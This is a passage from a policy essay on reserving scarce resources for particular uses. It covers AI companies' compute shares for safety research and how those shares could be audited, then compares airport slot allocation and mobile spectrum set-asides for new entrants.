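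Anthropic cautioned that the figure doesn't measure its total effort on safety research, which usually needs less compute than training a frontier model (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). That is fair, since researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. But a low share could also mean that researchers have given up asking for more. To tell the difference, outsiders would need to know how much compute the safety teams requested. A single week could also be unusual, for instance if a large training run was under way.

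Anthropic's 6% figure covers all of its safety research, so it is not comparable with the 1% to 2% reported for Superalignment, a single team at OpenAI. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

OpenAI's September 2026 data show that its researchers as a whole had more compute. The number of experiments per active experimenter in August was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI agents' time a day at customer prices, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI links the rise in experiments to coding agents but adds that its available compute had also "grown significantly".

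These data don't show how safety researchers fared. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, and does not report safety work separately. Experiments also vary widely in size. If total compute tripled and the safety share halved, safety researchers would have 50% more compute and could run more experiments, while the rest of the company's compute would more than triple.

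### A third of research budgets

In 2024, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan notes. A share of the current budget grows with the company, unlike OpenAI's original pledge. But a budget also includes salaries. Suppose a company spends $6 billion on research compute and $4 billion on staff. A third of the total is $3.33 billion. In an extreme case, the company could meet the target by spending $3 billion on safety staff and only $330 million on their compute, which is less than 6% of its research compute.

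Giving safety research a third of compute would be a much bigger change. If a company raised that share from 6% to a third without buying more chips, its capability research would lose 29% of its compute. Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, in which case progress would slow by about 16%. The company might also struggle to find enough good safety projects to use more than five times as many chips, and would be tempted to relabel existing work as safety research.

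An auditor would need detailed records to check compliance. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every job with its GPU-hours, owner, code and data. Companies would convert different chips into a common unit, then use AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs. Anything that makes models more capable would count as capability research, even if it also improved safety. Companies would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them.

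The definitions would still matter a great deal. In Dean and Larsen's invented example, 64% of compute goes to capability research, 4% to other research and 4% to classifiers that check for misuse. The other research is about 6% of all research compute, but the share would rise to 11% if the company also counted the classifiers as safety research.

Dean and Larsen also propose that companies describe about 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capability research, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute in that category were mislabelled, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. Readers would still have to recognise it from the company's own description.

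A determined company could also run capability research on chips outside the audit. Dean and Larsen think their basic method is too easy to cheat but that extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of total compute, an audit could show whether a company was devoting a third of its compute to safety, but it couldn't reliably distinguish 6% from none.

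## Airport slots and the rule for new entrants

Airlines have shared out time on crowded runways under formal rules since 1969, whereas AI companies and cloud providers have largely improvised their rules for rationing computing power. A runway, like a data centre, takes years to build, so a newcomer to a full airport can usually get in only if another airline gives up some of its runway time. Governments have tried several ways to get airlines to do this, mostly with small results.

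An airport slot is permission to take off or land at a particular airport on a set date at a set time. A round trip needs two slots, one to land and one to take off. More than 150 airports had slot controls in 2012, including all the major European ones, according to GAO's *Slot-Controlled Airports* (2012). GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits federal programmes for the US Congress.

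### How European airports allocate slots

The European Union's *Council Regulation (EEC) No 95/93* (1993) sets the rules for slots at crowded EU airports, and Britain kept the regulation after leaving the EU. Each country appoints a coordinator, who must be neutral between airlines, to allocate slots for each summer and winter season.

The coordinator starts with historic rights, the aviation industry's name for grandfathering. Airlines hold slots in series, such as 8 a.m. every Monday in the summer. As the European Commission (2011) explains, an airline that uses a series at least 80% of the time is entitled to the same series in the same season the next year. If the summer has 30 Mondays, an airline that flies on fewer than 24 of them without an accepted excuse loses the whole series.

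Slots that airlines lose or return go into a pool, along with any newly created slots. The coordinator offers half the pool to new entrants first, and other airlines can have whatever the entrants don't request. Under the European Union's (2004) definition, an airline is a new entrant if the slots it wants would leave it with fewer than five at the airport that day. A looser test applies on some routes with little competition. Most newcomers therefore get priority only up to four slots a day, or two round trips.

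The pool is small when existing airlines keep nearly all their slots, so even half of it gives new entrants little. The table shows how many slots new entrants could get at an airport with 1,000 slots a day.

| Slots kept by existing airlines | Pool | Entrants' half | Share of the airport | Entrants it could supply with four slots each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 50 | 5% | 12 |
| 960 | 40 | 20 | 2% | 5 |
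| 990 | 10 | 5 | 0.5% | 1 |

The slots in the pool may also be at the wrong times. At the American airports that GAO studied, slots that no airline held were mostly in the early morning or late evening. An entrant needs landing and take-off times that fit together, at hours when people want to fly.

Two round trips a day may not be enough to compete. GAO's *Airline Deregulation* (1996) reported that a newcomer generally needed about six slots to compete on a route, at least three of them at peak times, because business travellers want a choice of flights. The Department for Transport's *The Airports Slot Allocation (Alleviation of Usage Requirements etc.) Regulations 2025* (2025) raised Britain's threshold from fewer than five slots to fewer than seven, so an entrant can now have priority for up to six slots, or three round trips, a day.

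The change doesn't enlarge the pool. Twenty slots could give five airlines two round trips each, or three airlines three each with two slots left over. The change also lets airlines that want five or six slots at the airport compete for the same half with airlines that have none there.

### From airline committees to a slot market

American airlines used to allocate slots among themselves. On 27 April 1969 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) brought in the High Density Rule, which capped hourly take-offs and landings at five airports: Kennedy, LaGuardia and Newark near New York, O'Hare in Chicago, and National (now Reagan National) in Washington. The FAA intended the caps to be temporary but made them permanent in 1973 at every airport except Newark, where it had suspended them. This history comes from *Study of the High Density Rule* (1994) by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which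 enforces competition law.

At each airport, a committee of airlines decided who got which slots, and any change needed unanimous agreement, so any incumbent could veto a newcomer. After Congress deregulated the industry in 1978, many more airlines wanted slots and the committees often deadlocked, which left the old allocation in place.

In 1985 the government replaced the committees with a secondary market. It gave slots free to the airlines that held them on 16 December 1985, and from April 1986 it let holders sell or lease them. The government insisted that slots were operating privileges rather than property, and it assigned each slot a random number that set the order in which the government could take slots back.

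The government used that power almost immediately. In early 1986 it withdrew about 5% of the slots at O'Hare, National and LaGuardia and distributed them by lottery to airlines with few or none. The FTC's *High Density Traffic Airports* (1991) traced what happened to each of these slots. The winners parted with all but four within two years. They held the others for an average of 112 days at National, 118 at LaGuardia and 90 at O'Hare.

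Most of the airlines that won slots did not last long after parting with them. By mid-1990, Midwest Express was the only winner left at National and LaGuardia. America West and Air Wisconsin remained at O'Hare, and United was buying Air Wisconsin. Nobody picked 41 of the O'Hare slots offered in the lottery, 25 of which were for the half-hours beginning at 6.45 a.m. or 8.45 p.m.

If the lottery was meant to keep more competitors at the airport, it achieved very little. But it gave small airlines something valuable to sell, and the FTC's economists thought the sales probably moved slots to airlines that could make better use of them.

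In 1992 the FAA tried to stop lottery winners from quickly selling their slots. For two years, a winner could only swap its slots for others at the same airport or sell them to an airline that would still hold no more than 12. The FTC's economists objected that an airline might run a loss-making flight for two years just to keep a valuable slot. They preferred to ban quick sellers from later lotteries. European law has a similar restriction, which generally stops entrants from transferring their pool slots for two summers or two winters.

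### Who held the slots ten years later

GAO compared slot holdings just before the 1986 lottery with those in June 1996. The large holders in this table are two or three airlines at each airport and, at Kennedy, also a bank that held the slots of the airline TWA. The newer airlines are those that started after deregulation.

| Airport | Large holders, 1986 | Large holders, 1996 | Newer airlines, 1986 | Newer airlines, 1996 |
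|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Hare | 66% | 87% | 6% | 1% |
| Kennedy | 43% | 75% | 9% | 7% |
| LaGuardia | 27% | 64% | 15% | 2% |
| National | 25% | 59% | 17% | 3% |

The figures for large holders exaggerate the trend, because GAO followed the airlines that held the most slots by 1996. The figures for the newer airlines' decline don't have this problem. But many of those airlines went bankrupt or merged, and some would have done so under any slot rule, so the table can't show how much of the decline the slot market caused.

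The price of slots helps explain why the next generation of airlines didn't replace them. By 1996 a peak slot cost more than $2 million and an off-peak slot more than $500,000. A new airline needed at least three of each to offer a competitive service, which would have cost over $7.5 million, while the established airlines had received most of their slots free.

Newcomers with the money to buy slots often found no seller. United told GAO that it had not sold a slot at O'Hare for four years. In 1993 it sold slots at LaGuardia and National to USAir, already a major holder at both airports. Newcomers could lease instead, but about 22% of the leases in force in July 1996 were for less than three months. It is hard for an airline to hire staff and advertise a new route if a competitor can take back the slots at short notice.

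The US Department of Justice later explained that large airlines had little incentive to sell or lease slots to low-cost rivals, because the rivals' lower fares would reduce the large airlines' revenue. Suppose a slot would earn a low-cost airline $3 million and its current holder $1 million. If the low-cost airline's fares would also cost the holder $4 million on its other flights, the holder won't sell for less than $5 million. The low-cost airline won't pay more than $3 million, so the holder keeps the slot, even though passengers would gain from the sale.

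The FTC's economists nevertheless argued that the market had made entry easier, while GAO argued that it had failed entrants. Both could be right, because they compared the market with different alternatives. The FTC compared it with the committees, where a veto could shut out a newcomer at any price, so the market could be an improvement even if it left newcomers with only 2% of LaGuardia's slots. GAO compared it with rules that the government might have adopted, such as leasing slots to airlines itself or regularly withdrawing some for a new lottery. New York's port authority proposed withdrawing up to 3% a year.

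### Whether the large airlines hoarded slots

An airline hoards slots if it leaves them idle to keep competitors out. The FTC's economists looked for hoarding in FAA records for May and June 1990, which showed how many days each slot was used. If large airlines were hoarding, their slots should have been idle more often than small airlines' slots.

At O'Hare the opposite was true. United held 658 of the 1,488 slots in the sample and used them on 94% of days on average. American held 491 and used them on 93%. The law at the time required only 65%. After the economists allowed for other differences between slots, airlines with a larger share of O'Hare used their slots more. They found no clear relationship at National or LaGuardia. At Kennedy, large holders used their slots less, but the two largest, TWA and Pan Am, were in financial trouble.

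The economists also tested whether large airlines leased slots to weak competitors to keep strong ones out. United and American were renting slots from others, with United operating 20 more slots than it held and American 34 more. A second FTC study, covering September and October 1993, again found no sign that large airlines were restricting flights in this way.

These are good reasons to doubt that O'Hare's incumbents left slots idle, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the incumbents used them well. The 1991 study counted days of use, not passengers, and it acknowledged that an airline could also restrict service by flying smaller planes.

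GAO found some evidence of this in 2012. Flights at the four slot-controlled airports, Reagan National and the three around New York, were 75% more likely to use aircraft with fewer than 100 seats than flights at airports of similar size without slots. They were also emptier on average. This could be innocent, since business travellers like frequent flights and small planes make these affordable. But small planes are also a cheap way to keep a slot in use, because the 80% test counts every flight equally, regardless of the plane's size or how full it is.

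### How airlines pass the 80% test

The US raised its own minimum for slot use from 65% to 80% in 1992. When GAO examined how the FAA enforced the rule twenty years later, it found that airlines could average their use over all the slots they held in the same hour or half-hour. An airline with five slots could run four flights and rotate them so that each slot appeared to be in use 80% of the time. This let the airline always keep one slot idle and unavailable to competitors. The Department of Justice called this "babysitting", and an airline with only one slot can't do it.

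A stricter test can therefore be harder on small airlines than on large ones. In 1991 the FAA proposed requiring airlines to use each slot 90% of the time on weekdays. The FTC's economists calculated that 17 of the 19 slots American held at O'Hare between 6.45 and 7.15 a.m. would have failed. By moving flights from one slot to another, American could have kept 18 of the 19. If 19 different airlines had held those slots, most of them would have had to add flights to keep them.

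An earlier FAA plan that took account of this would have required 90% use from airlines with ten or more slots in an hour, 80% from those with five to nine, and 65% from those with four or fewer. The FAA dropped the plan because airlines opposed it and it would have been harder to administer. Another solution is to test each slot separately, as most coordinators outside the US do. GAO recommended this to the FAA, and four smaller airlines told GAO they supported it. Five airlines opposed it, four of which had large slot holdings.

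Enforcement also depends on good records. The FAA relied on airlines' own reports, did not routinely calculate how much each airline used its slots, and entered more than 5,000 trades and leases a season by hand. When GAO pointed out that at least one airline seemed to have used less than 80% of its slots at Newark, the FAA found that its own totals were wrong.

Even if the test were perfectly enforced, an airline could pass it with a flight nobody needs. British Mediterranean ran a service between Heathrow and Cardiff with no passengers, according to View from the Wing's *Slot Controls Don’t Reduce Flight Delays*. The same blog reports that when the FAA relaxed the test at Kennedy during runway works, American cut its flights there sharply, while Delta and JetBlue made no similar cuts. It concludes that American had been flying partly to keep its slots. American was also short of planes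 at the time because regulators had grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, but it cut flights on other aircraft types too.

The test leads to wasted flights, but without it airlines could keep any slot indefinitely without flying at all, and the pool would be even smaller.

### Waivers in the pandemic and in 2026

When demand for air travel collapsed during Covid-19, the 80% test would have forced airlines to choose between flying nearly empty planes and losing their slots, so governments relaxed it. In return, the European Union (2021) required airlines to release capacity they weren't going to use, and it temporarily allowed more airlines to qualify as new entrants.

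A waiver saves fuel and money, but it also protects incumbents when they would otherwise lose the most slots. Under the ordinary rule, a deep slump in demand would return many slots to the pool, and a patient entrant with cheap planes could build up a permanent position. With a waiver, the entrant can use released slots for a season, but the incumbent gets them back when demand recovers.

Britain relaxed its rule again in 2026, when conflict in the Middle East threatened jet fuel supplies. In April the body that allocates British slots accepted fuel shortages as a valid reason for not using them (Department for Transport, 2026). The government then proposed letting airlines hand back slots for the summer and winter seasons without losing their historic rights. The minister presented the regulations to a parliamentary committee on 9 June (Hansard, *Draft Airports Slot Allocation (Alleviation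 of Usage Requirements) Regulations 2026 Debate*, 2026).

Gatwick Airport challenged the regulations in court, and British Airways joined the case as an interested party. The High Court heard the challenge on 7 July and ruled against Gatwick two days later in *Gatwick v Secretary of State for Transport* (Johnson, 2026), as Norton Rose Fulbright's *High Court upholds airline slot alleviation Measures* (2026) reported. Airports and airlines see such waivers differently because airports earn fees from flights, while airlines want to keep their slot rights whether they fly or not.

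The law firm Burges Salmon argues in *Airport slot alleviation returns* (2026) that this kind of relief has become a normal part of British regulation. If so, incumbents can expect to keep their slots through any serious crisis, and new entrants will have to rely on the slots airlines give up in ordinary years.

### Extra slots and the failed auctions

Congress tried to help newcomers without taking anything from incumbents. In 1994 it told the Department of Transportation to grant entrants extra slots at O'Hare, LaGuardia and Kennedy when this was in the public interest and the circumstances were "exceptional". The department decided that a route with non-stop service already was not exceptional. It turned down Spirit Airlines, for instance, because Northwest already flew between Detroit and LaGuardia. This interpretation ruled out the cases in which a newcomer would have broken a monopoly.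 By October 1996 the department had received four requests and rejected two. Several newer airlines told GAO that they didn't bother to apply.

Congress had also asked whether the country still needed slot controls. The department estimated in 1995 that abolishing them would benefit passengers by $748 million a year across the four airports, after allowing for longer delays. It still recommended keeping them, partly because incumbents would lose the higher fares they charged at three of the airports.

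In 2000 Congress went much further and ordered an end to the High Density Rule at Kennedy and LaGuardia by 2007. In the meantime, it ordered more exemptions for new entrants and for small jets serving small communities. Airlines soon asked for over 600 extra slots at LaGuardia, and by September congestion there was causing a quarter of all flight delays in the United States. Exemptions help new entrants only if the runways have room for the extra flights, and LaGuardia's didn't, so the FAA had to restore a cap. Delays of 15 minutes or more fell from 330 a day in October 2000 to 98 a day the following April.

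The remaining option was to take slots from incumbents and sell them. In May 2008 the FAA proposed auctions at the three New York airports, and its final rules would have auctioned a limited number of slots in each of the next five years. Opponents feared that large airlines would outbid newcomers. Radio spectrum regulators have dealt with the same worry by reserving some licences for entrants or giving them discounts. Cohen, Coughlin and Ott (2009) reviewed the arguments for and against the plan and noted that nobody had yet used auctions at airports.

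The FAA never held a slot auction. GAO concluded that the agency had no legal authority to auction slots, according to *GAO Says FAA Lacks Authority to Auction Slots* by NATA, an American aviation trade association. A federal court suspended the auction rules in December 2008, and the FAA withdrew them in October 2009, citing the controversy, the court case and the recession.

The slot market had made this kind of reform harder. Since 1986 airlines had bought slots and used them as collateral for bank loans. They could complain that the government was taking something they had paid for, even though it had always said that slots were not their property. Taking rights back would be easier if they had an expiry date from the start. The FAA proposed expiry dates for LaGuardia slots in 2006, twenty years after it had created the market, and abandoned that plan too.

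### Transfers as a condition of mergers

Regulators have moved more slots when airlines needed their permission for something else. In 2011 Delta and US Airways wanted to exchange more than 300 slots, which would give Delta a base at LaGuardia and US Airways a stronger position at Reagan National. The government agreed on the condition that they sell 48 slots to airlines with less than 5% of the slots at the airport concerned. The sale was blind, so the sellers could not easily choose a weak competitor.

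JetBlue paid $32 million for 16 slots at LaGuardia and $40 million for 16 at Reagan National. The Canadian airline WestJet paid $17.6 million for another 16 at LaGuardia. Delta and US Airways received the money. Even after these sales, Delta's share of LaGuardia rose from 24% to 44% in about a year, and US Airways' share of Reagan National rose from 31% to 54%.

The merger of American and US Airways led to a larger transfer. The Department of Justice sued to block it in August 2013, partly because the combined airline would have held nearly 70% of the slots at Reagan National. Under the settlement that November, the airlines gave up 104 slots there and 34 at LaGuardia, along with gates at several airports. The US Department of Justice (2014) said the slots had gone to Southwest, JetBlue and Virgin America at Reagan National, and to Southwest and Virgin America at LaGuardia.

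The 104 slots were almost 12% of Reagan National's weekday total. Transferring them raised the low-cost airlines' share from about 6% to 18%, while the merged airline kept 57%. No lottery or entrant pool in the US had moved so many slots at one airport. The merging airlines received more than $425 million for the slots at the two airports.

The effect on fares was uneven. On Reagan National routes where American and US Airways had not competed, fares fell relative to those on comparable routes elsewhere between the first half of 2012 and the first half of 2016, by about 8% for round trips and 19% for one-way tickets. On routes where the two airlines had competed, the change was less favourable by about 5% for round trips and 21% for one-way tickets, which cancelled most of the gain. At LaGuardia, fares mostly held steady or fell.

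The low-cost airlines could choose their own destinations, so they didn't necessarily replace the competition that the merger had removed. Park (2020), who modelled the transfer at Reagan National, also found that such transfers can shift benefits from some passengers to others. For example, passengers travelling to a small city in Ohio might lose a flight because its slot is now used for a flight to Florida.

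The buyers were much stronger than the winners of the 1986 lottery. Southwest was already one of the country's largest airlines and could fill its new slots at once. One of the three new competitors, Virgin America, disappeared after Alaska Airlines bought it. The slot transfers helped airlines that were new to the airport but well established elsewhere, and a start-up with three planes would probably have gained nothing from them.

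### Slots for routes that serve the public

Airlines hold ordinary European slots, which aren't tied to a destination. An airline can use its slot to fly to a remote island one year and to New York the next, if the New York route is more profitable. A rule that helps new entrants doesn't prevent this, because they have the same incentive to switch.

EU law therefore lets a government reserve the slots that a route needs at a crowded airport if the route is under a public service obligation. The government can impose this obligation on a route that a region depends on but that airlines would not serve adequately by themselves. If the airline flying the route stops using the slots, another airline willing to meet the same obligation can take them over. If no airline is willing and the government doesn't seek bids, the slots go to another public-service route or back into the pool.

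This reservation is tied to the service, so the airline can't sell the slots or use them for a more profitable destination. The reservation also doesn't depend on the size of the pool. But somebody has to decide which routes deserve one, and a route that loses money may also need a subsidy.

American law has used exemptions for a similar purpose, such as those that gave small communities access to LaGuardia in 2000. It also reserves part of Reagan National's capacity by type of flight, and most of that share has gone unused. Private and other unscheduled aircraft may use up to 12 take-offs and landings an hour, but new security rules kept most of them away after the attacks of September 2001. Ten years later, in the summer of 2011, they used about one an hour. Nobody had reassigned the rest to airlines, although GAO found that the runways could handle more flights. Reserved capacity needs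 a rule for returning what its users don't want, such as the one for European public-service routes.

### Where the rules stood in 2026

The EU still gives airlines historic rights to their slots and new entrants priority for half the pool. In December 2025 the Commission was consulting on whether this system still works, according to *Airport rules on the runway* (2025) by EBAA, which represents business aviation in Europe. Airports want changes. *Studie zu knapp 6000 Strecken* (2026), on the German news site airliners.de, reports that their trade body, ACI Europe, cites an analysis of almost 6,000 routes by the consultancy Oxera. The analysis found that competition and capacity affect fares more than airport charges do. This finding also suits the airports because it draws attention away from their own charges and towards slots.

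Britain has gone further in helping entrants by raising its threshold to fewer than seven slots. In 2023, the Department for Transport consulted on redefining new entrants and restricting what airlines can do with newly allocated slots. The CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, says the government plans to review the whole system as airports in south-east England expand. The timing of that review matters because a new runway creates far more slots than airlines normally return. If a runway added 300 slots a day to the airport in the first table, and the current rule applied, entrants would have priority for another 150, more than seven times what they could get from a pool of 40.

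The US has cut back on slot controls instead. They ended at O'Hare in the 2000s and at Newark in late 2016, leaving them only at Kennedy, LaGuardia and Reagan National. At airports without slots, a newcomer doesn't need to buy or inherit the right to land, but it still needs a gate, and incumbents often control those too. In 1990, a GAO survey of the 66 largest American airports found that established airlines held 85% of the gates on long, exclusive leases.

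## Mobile spectrum reserved or discounted for new entrants

Radio regulators have more to offer newcomers than airport coordinators, who mostly share out the few slots that airlines return. Every few years a new band of frequencies becomes usable for mobile phones, and a government can decide in advance to keep part of it for companies that have little or none. Several governments have done this since the 1990s or have given newcomers a discount. (Frequencies for schools, scientists and emergency services follow separate rules.)

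A spectrum licence gives its holder the right to transmit on certain frequencies in a certain area for a fixed period. Two networks that use the same frequencies in the same place interfere with each other, so each mobile company needs its own frequencies. A company with more spectrum, measured in megahertz (MHz), can carry more calls and data.

### Why an incumbent may outbid a better user

Suppose a country has three mobile companies and auctions one new licence. A newcomer expects to make £300 million from it. Any of the incumbents could make an extra £100 million by adding the frequencies to its network. But the newcomer would win customers by cutting prices, which would cost each incumbent £250 million. An incumbent will therefore pay up to £350 million, of which £100 million is for using the licence and £250 million is for keeping a rival out, which economists call foreclosure value.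 The newcomer drops out at £300 million, and an incumbent wins.

Suppose the newcomer's lower prices would have saved customers £900 million. The country would then have gained £450 million from the new network (£900 million plus the newcomer's £300 million profit, minus the incumbents' £750 million loss), compared with the £100 million it gains when the incumbent wins.

The other two incumbents get the same protection for free, so each would rather let another pay for it. If entry cost each incumbent only £150 million, none would bid more than £250 million and the newcomer would win, even though the three together would lose £450 million. Incumbents are most likely to keep a newcomer out when there are few of them, or when one would lose far more than the rest.

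An incumbent may bid high without wanting to shut anyone out, because it already has masts, customers and a known brand, and can often build a new service more cheaply. A newcomer that expects to lose may also decide not to bid, to save the expense. *The Biggest Auction Ever* (Binmore and Klemperer, 2001) reports that in an early American auction, Pacific Bell let it be known that nobody would beat it in Los Angeles, and got the licence cheaply.

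Governments have used three main rules to help newcomers. A set-aside bars incumbents from bidding for some of the licences. A bidding credit gives certain bidders a percentage off their bids. A cap limits how much spectrum one company may hold, so it bars only companies that would exceed the limit. The table applies these rules to the example, adding a second newcomer that values the licence at £200 million.

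| Rule | Winner | Government receives |
|---|---|---|
| Open auction | An incumbent | £300 million |
| 10% credit for newcomers | An incumbent | £333 million |
| 25% credit for newcomers | The first newcomer | £263 million |
| Set-aside | The first newcomer | £200 million |
| Cap that bars only the largest incumbent | Another incumbent | £300 million |

With the 10% credit, the newcomer can bid £333 million and pay £300 million. That isn't enough to win, but it makes the incumbent pay more. With a 25% credit, the incumbent drops out at £350 million and the newcomer pays three-quarters of that. The set-aside is the surest way to bring in a newcomer, but the price depends on how many newcomers bid. If only one does, it pays the minimum price.

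### From hearings and lotteries to auctions

The United States gave spectrum away for most of the 20th century. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which issues the licences, held comparative hearings in which applicants argued over who would serve the public best. In the 1980s it began awarding mobile licences by lottery, which attracted speculators who had no plans to run a network and sold the licences they won.

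The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, complained in *Raising Revenues with the Auction Option for the Telecommunications Spectrum* that people flooded the FCC with applications to improve their chances. Free licences still had a cost for the country, because applicants spent large sums competing for them, as Hazlett points out in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum*. The FCC had tried to charge licence holders in the early 1970s, but the courts made it refund the money.

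The FCC began auctioning spectrum in 1994, and the first series of auctions raised $20 billion, twice the original estimate. Other countries continued to assign spectrum without auctions for longer. Britain chose its earlier mobile operators by judging their business plans, and they initially paid only about £40,000 each. India handed out licences in 2008 on a roughly first-come, first-served basis. According to Hyndman and Parmeter (2011), in *Efficiency or Competition?*, a later report estimated that this method may have cost the government $40 billion.

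Auctions ended the speculators' easy profits, but they also let incumbents pay to keep rivals out.

### Britain's fifth licence

In 2000 Britain auctioned licences for third-generation (3G) phones, which had high-speed internet access. Britain already had four mobile companies: Vodafone, BT's Cellnet, One2One and Orange. Engineers first advised that the spectrum had room for only four licences. Binmore and Klemperer, who led the team of economists advising the government, feared that no newcomer would bother to bid. They designed an auction that would have ended with sealed bids, so that a weaker bidder might win if a stronger one bid too low.

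The engineers then found room for a fifth licence. The government reserved the largest licence for a newcomer, let each bidder win only one, and switched to an ordinary auction with rising prices. The economists had also suggested bidding credits, but the government ruled them out.

A newcomer with its own frequencies would still need years to build masts across the country. Until then, its customers would have to use another company's network, an arrangement called roaming. The government tried to force the incumbents to allow this at a regulated price. One2One and Orange challenged the plan in court and won, though the government later succeeded on appeal. By then BT and Vodafone had agreed to offer roaming voluntarily.

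At first, only one incumbent had been willing to offer newcomers roaming, and only if it won a licence itself. The economists planned to let newcomers withdraw if that incumbent lost, unless another incumbent offered roaming. They expected the others to agree, because offering roaming would be an "unmissable opportunity to exclude a strong competitor".

Thirteen companies bid, nine of them newcomers. The auction raised £22.5 billion over 150 rounds, at least four times what the press had predicted. According to The Register's *3G auction ends with NTL departure* (2000), TIW, a Canadian-led company, won the reserved licence for £4.4 billion, while Vodafone paid £5.9 billion for a slightly smaller one. The £1.5 billion difference is a rough guide to what the set-aside was worth to TIW. It doesn't measure the cost to the government, because the reserved licence attracted newcomers whose bids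 also pushed up the price of the other four.

Hutchison Whampoa, a Hong Kong conglomerate, owned most of TIW's British venture. It soon sold 35% to two foreign phone companies at a price that valued the licence at about £6 billion. It also planned to spend £5 billion building the service, according to the South China Morning Post's *Ringing tills*. The new operator launched as Three in 2003 and later bought more spectrum in Britain's 4G auction.

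The set-aside brought in Three, which competed on its own for more than twenty years, but it didn't prevent mergers from reducing the number of networks. Orange and One2One's successor merged in 2010. Three merged with Vodafone in 2025, and Vodafone announced on 30 July 2026 that it had bought Hutchison's remaining 49% of the joint company for £4.3 billion. Britain now has three mobile networks, one fewer than before the auction.

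### The Dutch auction

The Netherlands copied the British auction a few months later but had five incumbents for its five licences, so any newcomer had to outbid an incumbent to win one. Deutsche Telekom, Hutchison and the Japanese company DoCoMo might all have bid against the incumbents but partnered with them instead.

Only one newcomer, Versatel, took part. During the auction, Telfort, an incumbent, wrote to Versatel and threatened to sue for damages if it kept bidding. Telfort argued that Versatel knew it could not win, so it must be trying to raise its competitors' costs or gain access to their networks. Versatel complained to the government, which did nothing, and Versatel then stopped bidding. The auction raised less than €3 billion, although the government had forecast almost €10 billion, according to *How (Not) to Run Auctions* (Klemperer, 2001).

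Klemperer had a stake in this comparison, since he helped design the British auction and had argued for a different design in the Netherlands, but he had also predicted the Dutch result. Britain also had the advantage of holding its auction first, when nobody knew who the strongest bidders were. Reserving a licence in the Netherlands would have left one incumbent without one. The set-aside was politically much easier in Britain because the government had an extra licence to reserve.

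### Instalment credit and NextWave

The FCC went further than Britain in its C block auction, which ended in May 1996. It reserved a whole block of mobile frequencies for smaller firms, gave small businesses a 25% discount, and let them pay most of the price in instalments over ten years. The largest winner was NextWave, a start-up that bid about $4.7 billion for 63 licences.

The instalments encouraged firms to bid too much. Suppose a licence will be worth either $150 million or $50 million, with equal probability. A firm that has to pay in full at once should bid no more than the average, $100 million. A firm that pays 10% now and can walk away from the rest can bid up to $136 million and still expect to break even. At that bid, it pays the balance and makes about $14 million if the licence is worth $150 million, and otherwise loses only its deposit, also about $14 million. The most optimistic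 bidder also tends to win an auction, and cheap credit makes it easier for that bidder to bid high.

Investors lost enthusiasm for wireless start-ups soon after the auction, and NextWave filed for bankruptcy in 1998. The FCC cancelled its licences and auctioned them again in 2000–01. In 2003 the Supreme Court ruled that bankruptcy law did not allow the cancellation, so NextWave kept the licences. A rule meant to increase competition had left much of this spectrum unused for years, and NextWave later sold most of the licences to large carriers.

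When the FCC tried to resell the licences, it again reserved some for smaller firms, and an incumbent barred from bidding for those took part through a front company. Hyndman and Parmeter cite a 2008 analysis by Cramton, Ingraham and Singer, who found that the incumbent won more licences at lower prices this way and made the genuine small bidders pay more.

Dividing the country into many small licences also had a drawback. Phone companies value neighbouring areas more together than apart, because customers want coverage when they travel. Bajari and Fox's study of the original C block auction estimated that using four large regions instead would have roughly doubled this added value. But few small firms could have afforded licences that large.

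Binmore and Klemperer drew on the American experience in advising against letting bidders pay through royalties, which would also have made default easier. British winners had to pay at least half the price almost immediately. Binmore and Klemperer still thought deposits of at most £100 million were too small for bids worth billions.

### Small-business discounts for DISH

The FCC kept offering bidding credits after the C block. In the AWS-3 spectrum auction, which ended in January 2015, a firm with less than $15 million in annual revenue could get 25% off. Two new companies, Northstar and SNR, claimed the discount on winning bids worth about $13 billion. The D.C. Circuit (2022), a federal appeals court, noted that both had "virtually no revenue". But the satellite-television company DISH, which had $13 billion in revenue, owned 85% of each, according to the Justice Department (2018).

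Next TV's *Court Won't Reverse FCC Call That Dish Controlled AWS-3 Bidders* reported that Northstar claimed a discount of $1.9 billion and SNR one of $1.4 billion. The FCC concluded from their contracts with DISH that DISH controlled both companies, so it counted DISH's revenue as theirs and refused the discounts. They said they could not afford all their licences at full price, so they bought some and gave up the rest. The FCC fined them hundreds of millions of dollars.

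The appeals court agreed in 2017 that DISH controlled the two companies, but found that the FCC had not properly warned them that they would get no chance to change their contracts and keep the discount, according to Justia's *SNR Wireless LicenseCo, LLC v. FCC, No. 15-1330 (D.C. Cir. 2017)* (2017). The FCC reconsidered and again refused the discount, and the court upheld that decision in 2022.

Enforcement saved the government $3.3 billion in discounts, but the abandoned licences, for areas as valuable as New York and Chicago, stayed unused for more than eleven years. Part of the delay occurred because the FCC's legal authority to hold auctions had lapsed, which had nothing to do with DISH. The FCC held no auctions for four years (Winslow, 2026, *FCC Raises $3.5 Billion in AWS-3 Wireless Auction*).

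The FCC resold the licences in June 2026, along with a few others. The three largest carriers, Verizon, T-Mobile and AT&T, won 194 of the 200, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Verizon Accounts for 88 Percent of AWS-3 Auction Spending* (2026). Small firms and rural companies could still claim credits, but these totalled $541,250 on winning bids of $3.57 billion, according to the FCC's *Public Reporting System* (2026).

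DISH's parent company, EchoStar, would have had to make up the difference if the sale had raised less than $2.9 billion. It bid as Conundrum Wireless and more or less kept bidding until the total passed that amount, according to Fierce Network's *Verizon emerges as biggest winner in AWS-3 auction*. It won two licences in Guam.

### Canada's new operators

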